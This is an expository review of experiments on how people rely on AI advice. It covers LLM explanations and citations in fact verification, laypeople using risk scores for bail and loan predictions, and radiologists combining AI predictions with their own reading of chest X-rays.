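Language models can write a fluent justification for a wrong answer, which makes them a harder test of the thesis than a maze. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) found that 80 crowdworkers checked claims faster with a model's explanations than with a search engine and about as accurately, but relied too much on the explanations when the explanations were wrong.

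In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to judge facts that an AI system had extracted from articles about wildlife conservation. The researchers arranged for 30% of the answers to be wrong. One group could consult the whole article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third saw a language model's explanation. The last column below is calculated from the two columns before it and the 30% error rate.

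| Support | Time per correct judgement | Judgements correct | Answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 45.8 s | 85.7% | 71.5% | about 26% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 s | 83.1% | 64.7% | about 19% |
| Explanation | 25.4 s | 80.8% | 86.5% | about 60% |

People given explanations missed more than half of the errors, but they also accepted about 98% of the correct answers, compared with 91% for people given the whole article and 84% for those given paragraphs. These rates give a d′, a measure of how well people tell right answers from wrong ones, of roughly 2.0 for the article, 1.9 for the paragraphs and 1.8 for the explanations. These are rough estimates from group averages, but they suggest that explanations mainly made people readier to accept answers and hardly changed how well they told right from wrong. The experiment also put explanations at a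 disadvantage, because its instructions led participants to expect a second AI to check each answer, whereas the researchers had told the model to justify it.

Links to sources helped people tell correct answers from wrong ones more than explanations did in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), where 308 people answered factual questions with help from a fictional AI system that was wrong half the time. Explanations raised agreement with correct answers from 67% to 78%, but also raised agreement with wrong answers from 78% to 83%. Links to sources raised agreement with correct answers to 73% and lowered agreement with wrong answers to 68%. Agreement with wrong answers started high because the researchers picked questions that most people get wrong.

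Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link, and the links would probably have helped more if they had. When the AI was wrong, participants who opened a source answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't, although the people who clicked may have been more careful anyway. Participants agreed with wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% when it was consistent. One self-contradictory answer claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave the populations as about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America.

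The way a model's reasoning is presented can also make it easier to check. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), people found the exact faulty step in a model's reasoning 85.2% of the time with an interactive graph and 66.1% of the time when they read it as ordinary text.

A citation seems to let a reader check an answer by comparing it with the source. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested this with 46 physicians, who answered dermatology questions alone and then again after seeing an AI system's answer and the passages it cited. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, but did not exceed the system's own. Physicians who had been wrong switched to correct advice in 77% of cases if they thought a citation supported it, and in 34% if they did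 not. But physicians who had been right switched to a wrong answer in 15 of 23 cases when a citation seemed to support it, and in 2 of 25 when none did.

These last numbers are small, and the researchers did not vary the citations experimentally. The physicians rated each citation after seeing the system's answer, so some may have found a passage convincing because they already believed the answer. The system was right 93% of the time when most raters saw support for its answer and 66% of the time otherwise, so the citations were informative. But a passage can discuss the right disease without establishing the diagnosis, and the physicians did not reliably notice the difference.

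Such false certificates are common. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) examined over 760,000 citations in answers from ten AI models with web search and found that 30.6% distorted their sources. Users may not penalise answers for this. In *Search Arena* (2025), irrelevant citations raised people's preference for an answer almost as much as supporting ones did.

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) disputes Fok and Weld's thesis. It argues that verifiability amounts to usefulness only where an explanation directly reveals the true answer, and that other explanations can help by being correlated with the truth. The dermatology citations were useful evidence without being proof, so the "only" in Fok and Weld's thesis is too strong. Their account does explain why people with a conclusive, easy check can reject errors safely, while people with suggestive evidence may accept more errors along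 with more correct answers.

### Why a forecast has no certificate

A judge at a bail hearing can check whether the arrests behind a risk score belong to the defendant, whether the age is right, and, if the score is a simple sum of points, whether the total is correct. These checks can catch mistakes, but they don't show whether the forecast is right. A defendant with a correctly calculated high score may never be arrested again, and a score based on someone else's record may be right by chance.

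A better explanation would not solve the problem. Fok and Weld describe two identical loan applications for which the AI makes the same recommendation, but one borrower later defaults and the other repays. Any explanation computed from the applications would also be identical, so a loan officer who used it to check the recommendations would have to reach the same verdict on both and would be wrong about one. In a maze, everything that makes an answer right or wrong is on the page, whereas a borrower's repayment may depend on an illness or a lost job months after the decision.

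In an interview, the officer might learn something that separates the two applicants, such as a job offer, but this would only make repayment more likely. Fok and Weld therefore recommend judging reliance by what a person could know at the time. They consider it appropriate to accept advice when the algorithm can be expected to do better than the person, even if the advice later proves wrong. To apply this standard, the officer needs to know how often the officer and the algorithm have each been right about similar applicants, which the application doesn't show.

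## Laypeople using risk scores for bail and loans

A person who cannot confirm a forecast may still be able to judge how far to trust the algorithm that made it. Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, tested this on laypeople recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. They asked whether people predict more accurately with a risk score, whether people can tell how accurate they and the algorithm are, and whether people use the score the same way for Black and white defendants. In March 2019, they had 1,156 people make predictions about defendants awaiting trial and 732 about borrowers.

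### How the experiment worked

Each participant read short profiles of 40 people, drawn at random from a pool of 300, and estimated a risk for each, from 0% to 100% in steps of 10. This was the risk that a defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again before trial, or that a borrower would not repay the loan. The profiles came from records of released defendants and of loans from the company Lending Club, so the researchers knew how each case had ended. About 32% of the defendants in the pool had violated the terms of their release, and 26% of the borrowers had defaulted.

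Green and Chen built the risk models themselves and aimed to make them resemble those in real use. The bail model used five facts: age, type of offence, earlier arrests, earlier convictions, and whether the defendant had missed court before. Participants saw these facts and the defendant's race and gender, which developers commonly leave out of such models. For loans, participants saw the same seven facts that the model used, including income, credit score and interest rate.

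The usual measure of such a model is its AUC (area under the curve), the probability that it gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen defendant who violated the terms of release than to a randomly chosen one who did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The bail model had an AUC of about 0.66, so it ranked roughly one pair in three wrongly. That is similar to the AUC of COMPAS and other scores that American courts use. The loan model had an AUC of about 0.71. AUC measures only ranking, so halving every predicted risk would not change it.

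To measure how close each estimate came to the outcome, Green and Chen used a version of the Brier score:

Brier score = 1 − (prediction − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the defendant violated or the borrower defaulted, and 0 otherwise. An estimate of 30% scores 0.91 if the outcome is 0 and 0.51 if it is 1. Participants received up to 5 cents per prediction in proportion to this score, which rewards honest estimates. Someone who believes the risk is 30% can expect an average score of 0.79 by answering 30%, but only 0.75 by answering 50% and 0.70 by answering 0%.

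Chance decided which of six conditions each participant was in:

- **No risk score:** participants saw only the profile.
- **Risk score alone:** they saw the profile and the model's prediction.
- **Default:** the answer form also opened with the model's prediction already selected, and participants could change it.
- **Prediction first:** participants made an independent judgement, then saw the model's prediction and could revise their answer.
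- **Explanation:** a list beside the risk score showed which facts had raised or lowered it.
- **Feedback:** participants saw the risk score and, after answering, learned how the case had ended.

### Accuracy with and without the score

Over all six conditions, participants averaged 0.768 on bail, compared with 0.803 for the model, and 0.793 on loans, compared with 0.823. Green and Chen also calculated a "gain" for each condition, which is how far it moved people from unaided performance towards the model's:

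gain = (S − S₀) / (M − S₀)

Here S is the average Brier score in the condition, S₀ the average without a risk score, and M the model's own average.

| | Bail: Brier score | Bail: gain | Loans: Brier score | Loans: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No risk score | 0.750 | 0 | 0.757 | 0 |
| Feedback | 0.751 | 0.011 | 0.779 | 0.327 |
| Risk score alone | 0.774 | 0.464 | 0.802 | 0.682 |
| Prediction first | 0.782 | 0.603 | 0.813 | 0.821 |
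| Model without people | 0.803 | 1 | 0.823 | 1 |
| Answering 30% every time | 0.781 | 0.58 | 0.806 | 0.74 |

The default and explanation conditions did not differ clearly from the risk score alone.

The last row is calculated from the number of violations and defaults in each pool. A participant who ignored the profiles and answered 30% for everyone would, on average, have done better than people who had the risk score alone. On bail, that participant would have done almost as well as those who predicted first. People without a risk score did no better on bail than they would have by answering 50% every time, which always earns 0.75.

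Part of the reason is probably that people overestimate the risk. *Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019) reports an earlier bail experiment with 554 people. Unaided estimates that were higher than the model's were 25 percentage points higher on average, while those that were lower were only 11 points lower. A risk score can therefore make people more accurate by bringing their estimates down to a realistic level, even if it does little to help them tell which defendants are riskier than others.

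Predicting first gave the best results in both settings, but its advantage over the risk score alone was small: 0.008 on bail and 0.011 on loans. If the two conditions were equal, chance would produce differences this large about 4% and 2% of the time. Neither difference would remain statistically significant after a strict correction for comparing several conditions, although getting the same result in both settings adds some support.

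Most of the improvement over unaided people appeared in participants' first answers, before they saw the risk score for the case. On bail, these answers averaged 0.772, so 0.022 of the 0.032 improvement came before the advice. Green and Chen infer that seeing the model's predictions on earlier cases had trained participants. Training alone cannot explain why participants who predicted first did better than those who were just shown the risk score, because both groups saw the same number of the model's predictions.

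### Why feedback made predictions worse

Telling people how each case ended eliminated the benefit of the risk score on bail and about half of it on loans. In this condition, 42.9% of participants gave exactly the model's prediction on the first bail case, before any feedback, and an average of 26.4% did on the other 39 cases. Many participants moved their answers to the ends of the scale. After the first case, answers of 0% became 1.8 times as common on bail and 2.8 times as common on loans.

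Green and Chen explain that every outcome was a yes or a no, and that many participants began to treat their own predictions the same way. Under the scoring rule, for defendants with a true risk of 30%, predicting 0% instead of 30% raises the score from 0.91 to 1 seven times out of ten, but lowers it from 0.51 to 0 the other three times. Someone who learns from one case at a time will mostly see the extreme prediction score higher, although it scores lower on average.

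### Could anyone have passed the reliability test?

At the end, participants rated their confidence in their decisions and the algorithm's accuracy, both from 1 to 5. Green and Chen compared these ratings with the participant's and the model's Brier scores on that participant's 40 cases. In every condition, more confident participants predicted no better, and the model had done no better for participants who rated it more highly. Green and Chen concluded that participants could not evaluate their own or the model's performance. Green later drew on this research in his case against human oversight policies.

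However, everyone saw predictions from the same model, and its measured accuracy varied between participants only because they had drawn different cases. Suppose two participants each draw 40 defendants to whom the model gives a 30% risk, and 8 defendants violate in one set and 16 in the other. The model's average Brier score is 0.83 for the first participant and 0.75 for the second. Both have seen the same 40 predictions, and unless they are in the feedback condition, they learn no outcomes and cannot tell which of them got the more accurate predictions. Differences this large are realistic. In the earlier experiment, where each person saw 25 cases, Green and Chen found that the model's average ranged from 0.69 to 0.91.

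In the survey, participants also rated the algorithm's accuracy. A sensible participant would take this to mean its accuracy in general, which was the same for everyone. If all participants had known it exactly, they would all have given the same rating, and the analysis would still have found no relationship.

A very well-informed participant would have had one clue. If a model's probabilities are reliable, its predictions of 10% score 0.91 on average and its predictions of 50% score 0.75, so it should score higher on a set with many low-risk people. To use this clue, the participant would have to understand the Brier score, trust the model's probabilities, and read the survey question as being about those 40 cases.

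Green and Chen also tested whether people followed the model more closely when its prediction was better. They measured the risk score's influence on each answer:

influence = (p − b) / (r − b)

Here p is the participant's estimate, r is the model's, and b is the average estimate for the same case by people who weren't shown a risk score. For participants who predicted before seeing the score, b is their own first answer. If b is 50% and the model estimates 30%, the model's influence on a participant who answers 40% is 0.5. The influence is 0 if the participant ignores the model and 1 if they copy it.

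The model's influence on participants rose with the quality of its prediction in only one of the ten combinations of condition and setting, the explanations condition for loans. But the quality of a single prediction depends on what happens later, since a 30% prediction earns 0.91 if the event doesn't happen and 0.51 if it does. Participants would largely have had to foresee the outcome to follow the model more closely when it did better. Someone who copied the model every time would have failed this test, because the model's influence on them would never vary, yet they could have expected to earn more than the average participant in any condition.

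These tests therefore show more about the information people had than about their ability. *Disparate Interactions* partly supports this reading. Its participants also rated how much the risk score had influenced them, which they could observe for themselves, and Green and Chen found that these ratings generally matched the measured influence.

Missing information does not explain everything. People in the feedback condition saw how each case ended, so they could have formed at least a rough idea of how well they and the model had done, but their ratings were no better than anyone else's. The question about confidence was also fairer than the one about the algorithm, because participants differed in how they predicted and the analysis adjusted for how well the model had done on the same cases.

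A lack of information should also produce no relationship between how much people follow the model and how well it does, but eight of the nine clear relationships were negative. In the bail setting, for example, people given the risk score alone followed the model less when it did better. This may be because the model's Brier scores tend to be best for low-risk people, and participants who overestimated risk found those predictions the hardest to believe.

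A better test of ability would be to give participants models of clearly different accuracy, show them a record of past predictions and outcomes, and check whether they relied more on the more accurate one.

### Experiments that leave out what people need to know

Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, see a similar problem across much of this research. They argue that researchers can call people's decisions flawed only if a perfectly rational person could have worked out the best decision from what the researchers provided. Participants need to know what they are deciding about, which answers they may give and how the researchers will score those answers. They also need enough information to work out how likely each outcome is. Like Fok and Weld, Hullman and her colleagues accept that the best decision may still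 turn out badly.

Hullman and colleagues examined 46 studies of decisions made with AI, published between 2018 and 2021. In 39 of these, the task had a correct answer that participants could not be sure of, and the researchers running them drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only ten of the 39 gave participants enough information to support such conclusions in at least one condition. In 25, the researchers judged participants' answers by a different rule from the one they used to pay them.

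The sample did not include the main 2019 experiment but included *Disparate Interactions*, which Hullman and colleagues counted among the ten, judging that its participants had enough information to find the best prediction. The reliability result remains doubtful, because people can have enough information to predict well and still be unable to rate a model on cases whose outcomes they never see. The accuracy results are safer, because Hullman and colleagues accept that an experiment with random assignment can show that advice changed people's accuracy, even when it cannot show that anyone decided badly.

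Participants also need a reason to make an effort. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 papers on crowd workers who made decisions with AI, and 41 of them mentioned a base payment but no bonus. Green and Chen did pay for accuracy, but over 40 bail cases, a participant who copied the model would have earned only about 6 cents more than the average participant who saw the risk score alone.

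### Comparing people with the best anyone could do

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, propose comparing participants with an imaginary rational decision-maker. This decision-maker sees the case, the person's own prediction and the algorithm's, and chooses one of the two predictions. The comparison uses three reference points:

- The *rational baseline* is the result of always following the algorithm or always following the person, whichever is better.
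- The *rational benchmark* is the result of choosing between them case by case, as well as the available information allows.
- The *mis-reliant benchmark* is the best result possible for someone who accepts the algorithm's advice as often as the real participants did.

The gap between the rational benchmark and the mis-reliant benchmark is the *reliance loss*, which comes from accepting too much or too little advice overall. The gap between the mis-reliant benchmark and people's actual results is the *discrimination loss*, which comes from accepting advice in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues express each loss as a share of the gap between the rational baseline and the rational benchmark.

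In the earlier worked example, the rational baseline is the algorithm's 85% accuracy. The rational benchmark would be 95.5% if the details of each case revealed who was right, which leaves a gap of 10.5 points. The reviewer who accepts 80% of correct opposing advice and 40% of wrong opposing advice accepts it in 24.6 of the 36 disagreements and reaches 86.2%. A rational decision-maker who accepted advice equally often would accept only correct advice and reach 94.6%. The reliance loss is therefore 0.9 points, or 9% of the gap. The discrimination loss, which comes from accepting advice in the wrong cases, is 8.4 points, or 80% of the gap, and accounts for almost all of the reviewer's shortfall.

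Case details can't realistically settle every disagreement about a forecast. Guo and colleagues come close to assuming they can in the upper estimate they use for their benchmark, because they treat the outcome of a unique case as something its details could have revealed. They also calculated a lower estimate by grouping similar cases, and report that it supports the same conclusions.

This approach may explain why the bail and loans experiment was unlikely to show people correcting an algorithm. Apart from race and gender, the profiles contained only facts the model had already used. If the model combined those facts well, the rational benchmark, which is how well an ideal participant would do, was barely above the model's own performance. Guo and colleagues found this pattern in Lai and Tan's experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, where the AI was so much better than people that a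 rational decision-maker gained little from knowing people's answers.

Guo and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment from *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* (Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton, 2021), in which laypeople predicted rearrest. Some saw an AI prediction from the start, and others saw it only after making their own. The original study found no clear difference in accuracy between the two groups. In the reanalysis, people who predicted first had a lower reliance loss, meaning that they accepted closer to the right amount of advice. Their discrimination loss was slightly higher, so they were no better at choosing which advice to accept. The difference in how much advice people accepted could also explain the small advantage of predicting first in the 2019 experiment, where accuracy was higher in the conditions in which people matched the model more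 often.

### Race and the weight given to risk

When the bail model's prediction was higher than people's unaided estimate, it raised their estimates more for Black defendants than for white ones. With the risk score alone, the model's influence in these cases was 0.50 for Black defendants and 0.12 for white defendants, a gap of 0.38. When participants made their own prediction first, the gap was 0.07. In every condition, participants also tended to go above the model's prediction for Black defendants and below it for white defendants. Green and Chen report a difference of 2.3 percentage points with the risk score alone, 4.1 with feedback and 0.6 when participants predicted first.

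These averages are unadjusted, and the Black defendants in the pool had more prior arrests than the white defendants, an average of 4.6 compared with 2.2. When Green and Chen accounted for such differences in *Disparate Interactions*, race itself no longer clearly predicted how far people departed from the model. People were apparently counting a defendant's record twice. However, race still predicted how much a high risk score raised people's estimates.

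Besides predicting risk, a judge deciding bail has to weigh it against the harm of jailing someone who has not yet had a trial. Green and Chen (2020), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, asked whether risk scores change this weighing. Their 2,140 participants, again laypeople, worked on bail or on government loans for home improvements. About a quarter estimated risks, and the rest decided whether to detain a defendant or refuse a loan. Half of each group saw a risk score.

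Some participants estimated risks and others made decisions, because asking the decision-makers about risk would have drawn their attention to it. The researchers used the average estimate for each case as a stand-in for the risk the decision-makers perceived. They then compared decisions made with and without the risk score at the same level of perceived risk.

The risk scores made people's predictions more accurate, but also changed what they decided at a given level of perceived risk. They became more sensitive to increases in risk when deciding bail, and more cautious at every level of risk when deciding loans. Green and Chen estimated through simulations that these shifts increased the racial disparity in detention by 1.9% and reduced lending by 8.3%. The simulations compared the observed behaviour with a hypothetical case in which the risk score changed only people's estimates of risk,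 so these figures are not the total effect of showing people the score.

People shown a risk score looked more sensitive to risk in bail decisions, but this could partly come from using average risk estimates to represent what each decision-maker believed. Individual estimates probably vary more when people have no risk score, so the average is a poorer guide to each person's belief. This weakens the measured link between perceived risk and decisions in the group without a score, so the group with one can look more sensitive to risk even if both give it the same weight. The greater caution on loans is harder to explain this way.

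### What a laboratory test with laypeople can establish

Experiments like these can compare ways of presenting an algorithm's advice. They assigned participants to conditions at random and drew cases from the same pool, so the feedback itself caused the harm seen among these participants. Without such a test, an agency might have introduced feedback as training. Green and Chen also calculated that the difference between the best and worst conditions with a risk score was equivalent to changing the model's own performance by 3.4% on bail and 4.3% on loans.

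The experiments also showed that these participants relied on the model too little, since they would have done better by copying it. Green and Chen's *Disparate Interactions* calls using a risk score "arguably a more challenging task" than predicting alone. The experiments did not show this, and the paper's participants predicted more accurately with the score than without it.

It is unclear whether judges would behave the same way. Green and Chen cite research in which judges showed many of the same biases as laypeople. They also cite evidence that experts can override some mistaken predictions, and evidence that experts use algorithmic forecasts less effectively than laypeople do. In *Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2020), a short summary of their experiments, Green and Chen say that tests on Mechanical Turk can diagnose problems in advance but cannot replace evaluation in real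 settings.

Testing judges on the same profiles would not settle the question, because the profiles included almost none of the extra information a judge may have at a hearing. The cases also included only defendants whom courts had released, so they cannot show how people would respond to defendants whom judges detained.

Judges may also use risk scores for purposes other than prediction. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), a study of criminal courts, reports that judges at pretrial hearings cited scores selectively to justify punitive measures. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) notes that earlier research on how risk scores affect judges' decisions relied on observational data or hypothetical cases, and proposes a method for studying this with field experiments.

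## Radiologists reading chest X-rays with AI predictions

The laypeople in Green and Chen's study knew almost nothing about a defendant beyond what the risk model had already used, but professionals often know more. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) examines whether radiologists have useful information that an AI system lacks, and whether they combine it well with the system's predictions. The researchers asked 227 professional radiologists to diagnose 324 past patients of Stanford University's healthcare system from chest X-rays.

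### How the experiment worked

The AI system, CheXpert, is a neural network trained on about 224,000 chest X-rays. It uses only the image to give a probability for each of several findings, such as fluid around the lungs. Radiologists normally also have the patient's history, which in this study consisted of the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The history can change what an image suggests. For example, a cloudy patch on the lung is probably pneumonia if the patient has a persistent cough, but cancer becomes more likely if they don't.

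The researchers switched the AI's predictions and the history on and off separately. A radiologist therefore saw the X-ray alone, with the AI's predictions, with the history, or with both. The experiment had three versions:

| Radiologists | Patients each | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| 159 | 60 | 15 patients in each condition, none seen twice |
| 33 | 60 | Every patient in all four conditions, at least two weeks apart |
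| 35 | 50 | Every patient first without and then with the AI's predictions |

In the largest version, no radiologist could be influenced by remembering a patient. The two smaller versions show how the same radiologist judged the same patient with and without the AI.

For each finding, radiologists set a slider to the probability that it was present and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The researchers compared their answers with those of five experienced chest specialists at Mount Sinai in New York, who assessed all 324 patients from the X-ray and the history. A finding counted as present if the average of the specialists' probabilities was above 50%, so "accuracy" in this experiment means agreement with the panel. The researchers used a panel because they could not take the correct diagnosis from medical records. Many of these conditions have no definitive test, and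 where one exists, doctors tend to order it only for patients whose X-rays look suspicious.

The main analysis covers two broad findings, airspace opacity (a cloudy area in the lungs) and abnormalities of the heart and the centre of the chest. The panel judged these present about 15% of the time.

### The average effect of the AI and of the history

The AI had an AUC of 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the radiologists. A statistical model that combined the AI's predictions with radiologists' unaided judgements reached 0.88, so the radiologists had information that could have improved on the AI's predictions.

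The next table shows how the AI's predictions and the history changed radiologists' work. "Error" is the distance between the probability a radiologist reported and the panel's verdict, which counts as 0 or 1. With the X-ray alone, the average error was 0.226 and a reading took 154 seconds.

| Added to the X-ray | Change in error (standard error) | Change in reading time |
|---|---|---|
| AI predictions | +0.003 (0.004) | +5.9 seconds |
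| Patient history | −0.009 (0.004) | +8.1 seconds |

Having the patient's history reduced radiologists' error by 4%. The AI's predictions had no clear effect on the error and made reading about 4% slower. Radiologists' reports moved about 18% closer to the AI's predictions, so they did not ignore them. Having the history did not help them use the AI better.

When the researchers used the other participants' average judgement as the standard instead of the panel's, the AI beat only 43% to 48% of radiologists, and seeing its predictions made radiologists slightly less accurate. Under every alternative standard, seeing the predictions improved accuracy very little or not at all. The evidence that the predictions gave no real benefit on average is therefore stronger than the evidence that the AI is more accurate than most radiologists.

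The benefit of the history is also less certain than it looks. The panel had read the same histories, so reading them could have brought radiologists closer to the panel whether or not the diagnoses were right. The benefit disappeared when the standard came from participants who had seen only the X-rays, though that standard could not reflect anything that only the history reveals. Without an independent test of who was ill, the experiment cannot fully separate better diagnosis from closer agreement with the panel.

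### Where the AI helped and where it did harm

The average combines two opposite effects. Radiologists became more accurate when the AI gave a finding a probability below 20%, and less accurate when its prediction was in the uncertain middle range. Seeing the AI's predictions would not make a rational radiologist who understood them less accurate on average, because the radiologist could disregard them. Agarwal and colleagues therefore conclude that radiologists were incorrectly combining the predictions with their own judgement.

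The AI also helped radiologists who had been unsure without it and harmed those who had been confident that a finding was absent. Chance may explain part of this pattern. Some confident judgements are more extreme than the radiologist's usual view of such an image, and a second reading would be less extreme even without the AI. Because most findings really are absent, this loss of confidence would look like harm from the AI. The comparison that groups cases by the AI's prediction avoids this problem, because the prediction is the same whether or not the radiologist sees it.

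### Two errors in combining the evidence

To explain the harm, the researchers modelled how radiologists revise their opinions. The model uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, because independent pieces of evidence can then simply be added together:

final log-odds = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (log-odds from the radiologist's own reading)

A radiologist who combined the AI's prediction with their own reading perfectly would give each a weight of 1 (b for the AI, d for their own reading), and would count only the part of the AI's evidence that their reading had not already taken into account. In the version of the model that best fitted the radiologists, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88, so they gave the AI much less weight than their own reading. In that version, they also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their reading, although both came from the same image.

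An invented example shows what the second error does. Suppose that 15% of patients have a condition, and that a certain shadow on the X-ray is ten times as likely in patients who have it. The shadow adds 2.30 to the log-odds, the natural logarithm of 10. The radiologist and the AI both notice the shadow and nothing else, so each arrives at 64%. The AI has added nothing new, and the right answer is still 64%. A radiologist who takes the AI's prediction for independent evidence counts the shadow twice:

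| | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Before seeing the X-ray | −1.73 | 15% |
| After seeing the shadow | −1.73 + 2.30 = 0.57 | 64% |
| After adding the AI's prediction in full | 0.57 + 2.30 = 2.87 | 95% |
| With the weights found in the experiment | 0.88 × 0.57 + 0.26 × 2.30 = 1.10 | 75% |

Double counting can even move a radiologist in the wrong direction. Suppose the AI takes the shadow into account but also detects reassuring signs the radiologist missed, and predicts a probability of 30%. The radiologist should come down from 64% to 30%. But 30% is twice the usual rate of 15%, so to someone who treats the prediction as separate evidence, it suggests that the condition is present. With the weights from the experiment, the radiologist would go up to about 68%. Similarly, when the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, seeing it raised the real radiologists' estimates on average,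 although the correct adjustment was downward.

Giving the AI too little weight is the safer of the two errors. If a radiologist counts only the new part of the AI's evidence but underweights it, their estimate moves in the right direction but not far enough. Agarwal and colleagues prove that the AI then can't make the expected outcome of a decision worse, as long as the radiologist weighs their own reading correctly. The two errors can also partly cancel out, as in the table, where underweighting the AI keeps the radiologist at 75% instead of 95%. Persuading radiologists to trust the AI more could therefore make their decisions worse if they kept double counting.

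The evidence for double counting is stronger than the evidence for underweighting. The model with double counting fitted clearly better than two models in which radiologists allowed for the overlap. But when the researchers corrected radiologists' unaided judgements for over- and underconfidence, the weights were almost equal, at 0.60 for the AI and 0.64 for the radiologist's own reading. The researchers also did not register this part of the analysis in advance.

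The radiologists may not have been reasoning badly. To use the AI's predictions correctly, they needed to know how far its errors overlapped with their own, and the training did not cover this. The researchers leave open whether the radiologists' mistake was in their reasoning or in their beliefs about the AI. Hullman and colleagues ask whether a rational person could have found the best answer from the same materials. By that standard, the experiment shows a harmful pattern but does not prove a flaw in judgement.

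### Giving each case to a radiologist or to the AI

If radiologists use the AI's predictions badly, a hospital could divide the cases between radiologists and the AI instead. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best way to use the AI's prediction to assign each case to the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist with the AI. They set the cost of a radiologist's time at $10 per patient and varied the cost of a missed diagnosis.

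For airspace opacity, the AI would decide almost every case if a missed diagnosis cost less than $100. If it cost far more, radiologists would take part in 51% of cases, mostly without the AI. Compared with having radiologists read every case unaided, this would reduce the harm from wrong decisions and save about $4.90 per patient.

The conclusion that cases should rarely go to a radiologist with the AI holds only if radiologists' errors in combining evidence cannot be corrected. If radiologists combined the evidence perfectly and a missed diagnosis cost $10,000, the AI alone would decide 21% of cases and radiologists with the AI would decide the rest.

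Dividing the cases means that nobody has to review the AI's prediction, the task Green considers so difficult, because either the AI decides or a radiologist judges independently. However, many of the policies Green surveyed restrict solely automated decisions and could rule this out. The calculation also treats one finding at a time. If a radiologist must look at the X-ray anyway to check for a broken rib, letting the AI decide about opacity saves little. Radiologists might also read differently if they knew they were receiving only the cases where the AI's prediction was uncertain.

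### A follow-up with fact-checking

The researchers calculated the division of X-rays from existing readings but did not test it. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) tested such a division in a different task. American laypeople judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. They could search the internet and earned a bonus for each correct answer. The AI was OpenAI's GPT-4o without internet access, and the researchers calibrated its probabilities against the known answers.

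In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements while seeing the AI's probability. They were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the AI's 73.3%, but they did worse than the AI when it was confident and better when it was unsure. When the AI gave a probability of 50%, people were right 62% of the time.

In the second stage, new participants judged statements under five arrangements. The table adds the AI alone for comparison.

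| Arrangement | Correct |
|---|---|
| People without the AI's predictions | 68.9% |
| People with the AI's predictions | 72.3% |
| People with a simplified, three-level prediction | 72.5% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest without its predictions | 74.7% |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest with its predictions | 74.9% |

Unlike the radiologists, these people became more accurate when they saw the AI's predictions, but they were still slightly less accurate than the AI alone when they reviewed every prediction. Dividing the statements between people and the AI was more accurate than either approach. When the AI handled the statements it was confident about, showing people its predictions for the rest made no clear difference. This agrees with the calculation for X-rays.

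The researchers had used the first stage to predict how accurate the other arrangements would be, and every prediction was within 1.6 percentage points of the result. So before adoption, an agency could use one experiment to rule out many poor arrangements without trying each of them.

People again gave the AI too little influence, but this time the main reason seems to have been overconfidence in their own judgement. In a model like the one for radiologists, they gave the AI's evidence a weight of 0.8 and their own a weight of 1.6. Of the statements they called certainly false, 29% were true. Correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by an estimated 1.7 percentage points, while giving the AI's evidence its proper weight would have raised it by only 0.1. Double counting also mattered less, because people's judgements and the AI's had little in common once the truth of the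 statement was taken into account.

Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves and are more open to it. The two experiments cannot test this idea, because they differ in the task and the AI as well as in the people.

In the first stage, people also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI put its chance of being true at 100% rather than 50%. The researchers found that this reduced effort did only modest harm to the quality of people's own judgements.

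They also calculated what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, assuming that people would respond to its probabilities as they had to GPT-4o's. With web search, the model alone judged 86.4% of statements correctly. If people reviewed all of its predictions, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. The best division would send 13.9% of statements to people and reach 86.7%, hardly better than the model alone. The researchers checked 20 of the model's apparent errors and found that 12 came from a wrong or ambiguous label in the database.

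### Whether training or a different display helps

Neither experiment compared people trained in how to weigh the AI's evidence with people who were not. To prepare, all the radiologists watched a video, read about the AI's accuracy and saw its predictions for 50 example X-rays. Before starting, they also had to answer correctly that the AI did not use the patient's history. They still treated its prediction as separate evidence, even though they knew it came only from the image they were looking at. Offering some radiologists a $120 bonus for accuracy made no clear difference.

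The fact-checking participants learned the correct answer after every statement. Their accuracy hardly changed over the session, but the experiment had no comparison group without feedback, so it cannot show whether the feedback helped.

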